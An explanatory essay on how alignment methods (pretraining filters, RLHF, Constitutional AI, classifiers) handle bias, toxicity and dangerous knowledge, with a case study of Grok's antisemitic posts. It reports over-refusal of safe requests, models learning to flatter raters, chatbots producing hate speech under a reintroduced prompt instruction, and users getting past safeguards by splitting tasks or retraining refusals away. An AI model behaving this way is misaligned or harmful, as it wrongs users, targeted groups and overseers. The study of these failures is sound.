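# Bias, toxicity and dangerous knowledge in AI systems: how alignment took up harms that law and society had already named

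## The three harms and the tools developers use against them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies also build them into tools that sort job applications or answer customers. These systems can cause harms that people understood long before the systems existed. A screening tool can reject applicants of one race. A chatbot can insult or threaten its user, or give working instructions to someone who asks how to make a weapon.

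These harms fall on different people. The rejected applicant usually never sees what the model wrote and can't know how it treated anyone else. The insulted user sees the whole response and can post a screenshot. The user who wanted weapon instructions is satisfied with the response and won't complain to the developer.

Alignment is work to make an AI system behave as its developers, its users or society intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the phrase to research from around 2016. By comparison, the US Civil Rights Act dates from 1964 and the Biological Weapons Convention from 1972. Definitions of alignment still vary. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe when it is unlikely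 to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour, because a model that produces slurs as its developer intended would count as aligned.

The field also hasn't settled which values it means. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. Discrimination, abuse and weapons knowledge look like convenient targets by comparison, because people outside the field had already worked out what was wrong with them.

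### How a model learns prejudice, abuse and hazardous facts

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model repeatedly predict the next word. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text plausibly.

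That procedure does not separate good text from bad. A model that predicts a forum thread full of racial abuse well gets a lower error than one that does not. If writers usually make the engineer a man and the nurse a woman, learning that habit also lowers the error, as does learning how to culture a bacterium. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, gives the example of a base model that receives only the title "Manual: How to Make Anthrax at Home". The model will probably continue with a plausible manual, which may be accurate if the training data contained the instructions. Larger models also memorise more of their data, including specialist knowledge, so this hazard grows along with the abilities that developers are trying to improve.

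Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can also make it less useful for legitimate work. A model without any virology, for example, would be no use to someone developing a vaccine. Knowledge that serves both legitimate work and weapons is usually called dual-use knowledge. Slurs mostly do not pose this difficulty, because a model would be little worse for losing its command of racial abuse, though a tool for moderating comments does need to recognise the words.

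Smart and colleagues relay the objection that harms from AI systems follow from basic design choices, including the choice of data, and should not be treated as accidents that nobody could have foreseen. This seems right for pretraining. A company that trains a model on the open internet can expect it to be able to write abuse, even though hardly anyone sets out to build such a model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on requests paired with good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They collect prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, and people mark which of several answers to each prompt they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. They then train the language model further to produce answers that score higher. One result is refusal,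 in which the model declines a request, often in a stock phrase. Millière reported that ChatGPT politely declined when a user asked it for hate speech or for instructions to make a bomb.

Post-training changes how a model answers but seems to have much less effect on what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making a model resist tampering. Such a quick reversal would be surprising if the underlying knowledge had been removed.

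### Where a developer can act

Developers can remove harmful text from the training data before pretraining. The common practice is fairly crude. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes simple filters that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a small amount of harmful content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

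In post-training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests and to be polite. Beam's developers trained one copy of the pretrained model for safety and another with large-scale reinforcement learning, then trained the final model to combine the behaviour of both. The weakness of post-training is its reliance on human judgments. Raters make mistakes and have biases, and a model that learns to win their approval may learn to flatter them.

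Writing a system prompt takes less work than retraining a model. The prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to change how the model behaves. In 2023 the *New York Times* published a long exchange in which Microsoft's Bing Chat declared its love for the reporter and wrote of a desire for destruction. Microsoft then added instructions that answers "must not be accusatory, impolite, controversial, or defensive", and according to Millière the chatbot became much more acceptable. Users can often extract such instructions or persuade the model to ignore them.

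A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry would go automatically to a less capable model. Classifiers also stop some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. For the next version, Anthropic promised programmers in *Made with Fable 5.1* about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter, partly because it had decided to let people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

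Finally, developers choose who gets access to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone, and released the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1, to vetted people in cybersecurity and the life sciences. By contrast, anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Whoever downloads it can leave out the system prompt and the classifier and train the refusals away, so the selection of training data is the measure most likely to keep working.

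None of these measures is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowdsourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their developers' policies. Users can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that if an attacker gets past one, another will stop the attack.

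### Why the tools fit some harms better than others

A request for bomb instructions is plainly dangerous, so a classifier or a refusal can stop it immediately. Discrimination is rarely visible in a single exchange. A rating of 6 out of 10 for one applicant contains nothing offensive, and the bias becomes apparent only when someone compares hundreds of ratings and finds that equally qualified people with different names got different scores. An RLHF rater comparing two answers about the same applicant will probably miss it too. In its table of harms and remedies, *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists refusal training and content classifiers for violence. For discrimination, it lists RLHF, written principles and the removal of bias from datasets.

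Abuse is also complicated because people sometimes ask for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Users and outside developers can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, while defaults apply only until someone asks for something else. The policy against abuse has lower authority than a hard rule, so a user who asks the model to "roast" them should generally get the insults. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names harm minimization as one of them.

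### Allocation and representation

Researchers who study bias distinguish two ways a system can wrong a group. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says an allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A screening tool that rejects applicants of one race does allocational harm, while a chatbot that tells jokes about people of that race does representational harm, even if nobody is denied a job as a result. Some researchers add a third kind, quality-of-service harm, which arises when a system works less well for some groups.

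Representational harm is far easier to measure than allocational harm, because a researcher needs only the model's output. Measuring allocational harm requires tracking a decision's real-world effects. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of such research, found that recent work on harmful outputs still centres mostly on representation.

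The difference between representational and allocational bias matters partly because one does not reliably predict the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) more cautiously places representational harms "often upstream" of allocational ones, and notes that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that generated text causes. Blodgett and colleagues found that many papers naming both harms justified a focus on stereotypes by imagining later effects on hiring that nobody had measured. The link is plausible, but removing stereotypes from a chatbot's answers does not show that the same model screens applicants fairly.

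### Three degrees of identification

Law or society may already have identified a harm in one of three ways. The strongest is a legal rule, where a statute, treaty or court decision forbids the conduct, such as rejecting applicants for their race. A weaker one is a social norm, where most people agree that something is wrong but no law forbids it. Much chatbot abuse belongs here, since being rude is generally legal, although threats and some hate speech are not. The weakest is a warning from specialists about a harm that has not yet happened or that the public has not noticed.

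One subject can fall under more than one of these. Treaties and criminal laws ban biological weapons, but they do not necessarily ban every explanation of how such a weapon works. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules, uses shoplifting as an example. In the United States, a general explanation of how to do something illegal is protected speech by default, as long as it does not direct or incite the act. A chatbot that declines to give shoplifting tips is therefore following a norm rather than a law, regardless of what its developer writes about applicable laws.

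Developers have also responded to specialists' warnings. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They based this precaution on test results and expert judgment. Lawmakers have begun to regulate the developers themselves through the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but for general-purpose models these laws mostly cover transparency, risk management and incident reporting.

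The harm with the firmest legal rule against it does not always get the most attention from developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the safety frameworks in which twelve companies set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. Eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, but only two, Nvidia's and Cohere's, mention unlawful discrimination. The companies wrote these frameworks mainly to address catastrophes, so the gap does not prove that they neglect discrimination. It does suggest that a statute against a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer's framework to cover it.

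That bears on a common account of this history, in which alignment responded to these harms only after law or society had identified them. For discrimination, the order of events is close to trivial, since the statutes are half a century older than the models. The account is more substantial if it means that developers acted because others had named the harm, and that they adopted the others' definition of it. Evidence against this would be a developer who guarded against a danger that nobody outside the field had named, or a researcher who probed a model and found a form of prejudice that no one had thought to look for. Hiring ought to fit the account best. The account is most open to challenge where specialists gave the warning, because some of them worked for the companies that then built the safeguards.

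## Training language models to produce less toxic text

### Hate-speech law, moderation and Tay

Governments restricted hateful speech for decades before modern chatbots existed, but they never agreed on where to set the limit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Germany criminalizes incitement to hatred, and its criminal code has explicitly covered Holocaust denial since 1994. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation because its First Amendment protects most hateful speech short of threats and incitement to imminent lawless action, including some speech that is a crime in Germany. Hate speech laws also mostly concern public speech, so a chatbot that insults its user in a private conversation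 probably doesn't break them.

Social media companies wrote rules that were often stricter than American law and hired people to enforce them. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar describe this moderation as largely reactive and dependent on taxing manual work. They say automation is mostly limited to simple classifiers and software that recognises copies of known material. Moderators usually act after someone has written a post, whereas a developer can, in principle, train a model not to write abusive text in the first place.

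Microsoft showed the need for less toxic language models in March 2016, when it released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Some users set out to provoke it, and in less than 24 hours it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, as Motherboard reported. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch for "the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee said that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never met such abuse. Microsoft was responding to a social norm that hardly anybody disputed in this case. American law did not oblige it to apologise for the opinions Tay posted.

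### Measuring toxicity automatically

Nobody can read everything a language model writes, so researchers needed an automated measure of abuse. Many adopted Perspective API, an online tool that Google's Jigsaw unit had built to help moderate comments. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, *RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020). The tool scores text from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find it toxic. Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

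That definition comes from running comment sections and has little to do with hate-speech law. A polite essay arguing for denying some minority the vote might score as less toxic than a cheerful obscenity between friends.

The scorer was built to rate comments, and it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 97% of the time. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents, but only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The correlation between their judgments and its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts, so the scorer seems to be less reliable on machine-written text, which researchers most wanted to score.

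To build their test, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Perspective rated about 77,000 of the prompts non-toxic. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers calculated two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

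GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on harmless ones. Even a model set to imitate Wikipedia reached 44% on harmless prompts. Some of the worst prompts contained nothing offensive and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

A figure of 50% does not mean that half of GPT-3's output was toxic. Suppose that 3% of a model's single outputs are toxic. The chance that one output is clean is then 0.97, and the chance that 25 in a row are clean is 0.97^25, or about 47%. The chance of at least one toxic output is:

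1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 53%

So a fairly rare fault produces an alarming headline figure. The measure is still reasonable, because a company that serves millions of people will see these rare outputs every day. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on one of its large models, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for an application. At that rate, 22% of batches of 25 outputs would contain at least one toxic one.

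The score depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor to the test, draws ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. The imaginary model with a 3% fault would score 26% on it without having improved. The newer test also reports average toxicity across all outputs, which does not depend on the sample size in this way.

Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Its toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 48%. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords reduced this only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic web text reduced it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it writes, reduced it to 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Because PPLM was so slow, the researchers sampled only ten continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce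 toxic text. With 25 samples the figure could have been as high as 37%, so further training on non-toxic text, which doesn't slow generation, may well have worked better.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained GPT-3 to write answers that people judged to be better, rather than targeting toxicity alone. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and their procedure became the template for later chatbots.

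OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a test of spotting sensitive and harmful content. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and others they had made up themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than writing and yields a lot of data: an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, whose scores have a precise meaning. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, then:

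P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answers A and B have the same score, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is about 88%, and if it scores 4 points higher, about 98%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

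To fit the scores, the training software computes the penalty −log P for the choice the contractor made. If the reward model scored A 2 points above B and the contractor preferred A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the contractor preferred B, it is about 2.13, and the software adjusts the parameters much more. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns to predict the contractors' choices. It predicted about 72% of them correctly, and about 70% for contractors whose choices it had not seen in training. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

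In the last stage, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would find strange text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the earlier model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Some versions also mixed in ordinary pretraining, because RLHF had made the model worse at tasks such as translation, a loss researchers call an alignment tax.

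This mathematics does not refer to toxicity, so the model becomes less abusive only if raters mark abusive answers down, and only by as much as they weigh abuse relative to everything else. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these goals conflicted. For the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

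That choice probably explains much of the modest result on toxicity. When the researchers added an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and human raters confirmed this. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

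InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 in the researchers' tests. These used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun, and measured how strongly the model favoured one sentence over the other. A model with no preference splits its probability evenly, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits. The respectful instruction made InstructGPT look more biased. The researchers suspected that the instruction made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical, so the test may measure confidence as much as prejudice.

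The project used the vocabulary of discrimination law only in its evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, including whether the output "denigrates a protected class". Too few outputs did so for a statistically meaningful comparison between models.

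### Writing the principles down

Preference data leaves the developer's standards implicit in tens of thousands of choices. Three other projects wrote their standards down, which is how law and rights documents most directly entered training.

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes work done at OpenAI before InstructGPT. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories, wrote a position on each, and hired a professional writer to answer questions in keeping with those positions. The dataset had only 80 answers, each 40 to 340 words long. Seventy concerned broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten targeted areas where the model had done badly, with questions such as what makes a person beautiful.

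Solaiman and Dennison gave a rationale for each position, often citing law. The model should oppose terrorism, partly because threatening it is a felony in the United States. It should not diagnose illness, because California requires a licence for that. On injustice, it should oppose prejudice against protected classes under international law, and the list of protected groups came from US and UN guidelines. The position on beauty has no legal basis. It says that attractiveness is subjective and that promoting one standard risks reinforcing unhealthy or imperialist ideals. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that the positions reflected a US perspective, the one they felt able to model.

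The method worked best on the largest model. Before the extra training, the biggest version of GPT-3 had the highest average toxicity score of any size, and afterwards it had the lowest. Human raters who didn't know which model they were reading also found the retrained model's answers closer to the stated positions. On most tests of general ability, its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. The researchers also trained a comparison copy on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which lowered toxicity much less than the targeted answers did. The test was small, with 40 questions and three answers to each. The trained models also acquired some new associations. The most common description of Jewish people changed from slurs and references to genocide to "Intelligence", a kinder stereotype.

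Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned standards for a chatbot called Sparrow into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). They gave each rater one rule and asked them to try to get the model to break it, then judge whether it had. They trained one reward model on these judgements and others on general preferences, and used both kinds to train Sparrow.

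Glaese and colleagues based their rules on kinds of harm already described in research, rather than on the untrained chatbot's failures, because it rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it. Their sources included a taxonomy of abusive language online and a study of microaggressions. They then looked for examples of the model breaking the rules. An in-house lawyer advised on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice. This fits the idea that developers adopted other people's definitions of harm, though the definitions of abuse came much more from academics than from legislators.

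Raters who tried to make the trained Sparrow model break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, less often than with the baseline models. The researchers warned that their methods could amplify unfairness between groups even as the model followed its rules more closely. Raters can't see this unfairness when they judge one conversation at a time.

### Constitutional AI and the Universal Declaration

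Anthropic replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In their example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the same model to criticise its answer and look for content that was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be a crime. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against doing it.

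They repeated this for about 183,000 provocative prompts, with four rounds of criticism and revision each, and drew one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model on the revised answers. In the second stage, they gave a model two answers and one principle, and it estimated which answer fitted the principle better. These estimates replaced the contractors' comparisons about harm, and the rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the roughly 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness.

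When Bai and colleagues let the AI judge reason step by step before choosing between responses, it assigned almost all the probability to one response every time, and the assistant trained on those judgments gave extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the sigmoid formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4, so no single comparison could push the scores far apart.

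Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it hardly ever gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers had asked the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, while the human judgments used to train the older assistant had rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new assistant became preachy or told users in stock phrases that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

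None of this work depended on human rights law. Bai and colleagues described their 16 principles as chosen in a fairly ad hoc way for research. In 2023, Anthropic published the principles behind its first public chatbot in *Claude's Constitution*, and eight of the 58 refer to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by number. Under the principle for Article 2, the model should prefer the answer that is least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on grounds including "national or social origin, property, birth or other status". The quoted words are almost unchanged from the Declaration, which the UN adopted in 1948.

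Anthropic chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because people from different legal and cultural traditions had drafted it, and called it "one of the most representative sources of human values we could find". Its drafters in 1948 had not considered data privacy or online impersonation, so the company filled some gaps with principles inspired by Apple's terms of service. Other principles came from Sparrow's rules, and more than half came from Anthropic's own research.

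Anthropic published no comparison of Claude with and without the Declaration, so it is unclear how much difference the Declaration made. Bai and colleagues had found that using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores. Anthropic later reported that a short, general instruction to avoid toxic, racist or illegal answers worked remarkably well, while long and specific principles tended to work worse. By the time a model is trained on any principles, it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about racism, so a short instruction may be enough to make it use what it has learned. If that is right, the Declaration did more to justify the standard publicly than to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic has since moved from a list to a long description of Claude's intended character, *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

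### Errors in the scores and the preference data

Every method so far relies on some judgment of what counts as abuse, and errors in those judgments affect some groups more than others. Gehman and colleagues cite several studies which found that toxicity scorers overestimate toxicity in African American English. The scorers also give higher scores to text that merely mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". These errors arise partly because the scorers rely heavily on individual words. Speakers may use the same word as a slur, reclaim it or use it affectionately, and a scorer that relies mostly on the word itself cannot distinguish these uses.

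A developer who filters training data with such a scorer will remove too much text by and about the people the filter was supposed to protect. Ouyang and colleagues cite a finding that efforts to reduce toxicity can make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups. Solaiman and Dennison knew Perspective was biased, so they used human ratings alongside it. A later section covers a separate problem, the prejudice that language models themselves show towards speakers of a dialect.

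Human preference data has its own defects. In 2022 Anthropic released a dataset called Helpful and Harmless, which researchers have since used to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot and then marked the more harmful of two replies, which made the other the preferred one. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted varied data. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

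For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for a good reason or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so another reader might classify some differently, but a great many labels would have to change for the data to look good.

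A reward model learns only that one answer was preferred to another, so it can't distinguish a good answer from one that was only less bad than the alternative. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the data to see what they would learn. GPT-2 refused almost nothing when trained on only the helpful part. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests, but also 34% of safe ones.

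The rate of false refusals varied widely with the group a prompt mentioned. Crowdworkers had often mentioned groups such as Muslims and Jews when trying to provoke the chatbot, so these words appeared more often in the harmless part of the data. The auditors inserted 50 different identity terms into each of 50 prompts about discrimination. Their GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Removing every training example with an identity term reduced refusals of safe requests to 23%, but refusals of unsafe requests also fell, to 49%.

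These weak models predate modern safety training, so the percentages can't be taken to describe current chatbots. They do show how training against abuse can create a quality-of-service harm, in which a model answers questions about the elderly but apologizes instead of answering when people ask innocent questions about their own ethnic group.

### Accidental and deliberate abuse

Narayanan and colleagues argue that RLHF and similar training have largely solved the problem of models producing toxic text for unsuspecting users, but that such training is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. Such a person can retrain an open-weight model, or pay someone to do it, until the refusals disappear. Training is of some use against people who have neither the skill nor the money. A teenager who wants help bullying someone will use an ordinary chatbot, where training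 is one defence among several, along with monitoring and account bans.

They explain companies' actions largely in commercial terms. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it often repeated offensive stereotypes, which made it unfit for a consumer product. Meta released a model called Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT followed a couple of weeks later. Companies had little need of a law to motivate them when they couldn't sell a product that insulted people, but the public's sense of what is insulting still sets the standard.

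The evidence supports the part of the argument about deliberate abuse, with some qualification. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3, as the argument predicts. But training made Sparrow's raters less successful when they deliberately tried to get it to break its rules. These raters could only talk to the model, so they were more like the teenager than a determined attacker.

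Published measurements support the half of the claim about accidental abuse less clearly than one might expect. InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default, but the researchers had deliberately included many toxic prompts, so this was a poor test of what unsuspecting users would encounter. Better evidence is that companies could release chatbots to the general public at all. Over-refusal is also an accidental harm, and safety training caused it in the Helpful and Harmless experiments.

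The distinction works poorly when the user and the victim are different people. Narayanan and colleagues think it silly to blame a developer when a chatbot insults a user who tricked it into doing so. But the people who read Tay's posts on Twitter had not tricked Tay, and those who later saw antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had not tricked Grok.

Companies can also reintroduce toxicity unintentionally. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to different versions of Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023. The original had a toxicity probability of 17%, which training on general instructions reduced to between 5% and 6%. The researchers also trained 154 versions to reflect the values of particular kinds of people, as a company might do to personalise an assistant, and these averaged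 31%. The training texts do not obviously explain the increase, since only five of more than 8,000 scored as even potentially toxic. Some of the values themselves, such as a desire for power, seem to have made the models more hostile.

Llama 2 is far behind the chatbots that people use in late 2026, and its scores do not show how often those chatbots are abusive. The result on bias may be more durable. Choi and colleagues also gave the models openings that mentioned a disfavoured group, such as "The dumb grandpa had a job as", and counted how often the continuation was negative about that group. The instruction training had cut toxicity by about two thirds, but it doubled the share of negative continuations, from under 8% to over 15%.

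## Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where users can tag Grok in a discussion and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and violent messages, some praising Adolf Hitler, as JNS reported in *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a few lines of text for Grok's behaviour.

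xAI began deleting the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company's first statement said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

### An old instruction in the prompt

xAI published a fuller explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the model had brought back a set of discarded instructions. They remained active for 16 hours. One of them made Grok mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI also singled out a line telling Grok not to be afraid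 of offending people who are politically correct. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

A few lines of text can have this effect because each word a model writes depends on both its training and all the text before that word. For Grok, that text includes xAI's instructions, the discussion on X and what Grok has already written. Post-training makes abuse unlikely after ordinary text, but it can't cover every possible text. It also makes a model more likely to follow harmful instructions, as it did with InstructGPT.

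Suppose post-training has cut the chance of an abusive reply to 1 in 10,000. A new instruction that multiplies the odds of abuse by 1,000 would raise that chance to about 9% without changing any of the model's parameters. Deleting the instruction would bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

If Grok is instructed to match the tone of a discussion, then in a thread full of neo-Nazis it is being told to write what post-training was meant to suppress. Once Grok has posted one such reply, that reply can become part of the text it matches next. In a thread about football, the same instruction would probably just make Grok chattier, so a developer who tried it only on ordinary threads might well have noticed nothing wrong.

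xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that nobody had to retrain Grok to cause it. But a model with firmer training would have matched the tone of a thread only up to a point, and Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model. While the cause was still unclear, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected an early release of Grok 4, the next version, and said a fix would probably require retraining. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer calls filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". If xAI's account is right, removing the instruction did repair this fault, but it left Grok just as responsive to the next bad instruction.

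The company also called the episode an isolated incident, which is hard to accept. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in conversations and expressed doubt that Hitler had killed six million Jews. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to monitor Grok constantly, control who could edit the prompt, and publish the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. In February an xAI engineer had told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. X users noticed both changes before the company did.

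In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, American legislators asked xAI about those promises, including which checks it had introduced after May and whether its tests before the July update had shown any warning signs. xAI's account suggests that the May measures failed partly because they protected the prompt against an employee acting without permission, whereas in July the instructions came back through an update to other code.

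### Millions of images in nine days

Grok could also edit photographs that people posted on X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users rushed to try the feature, often asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

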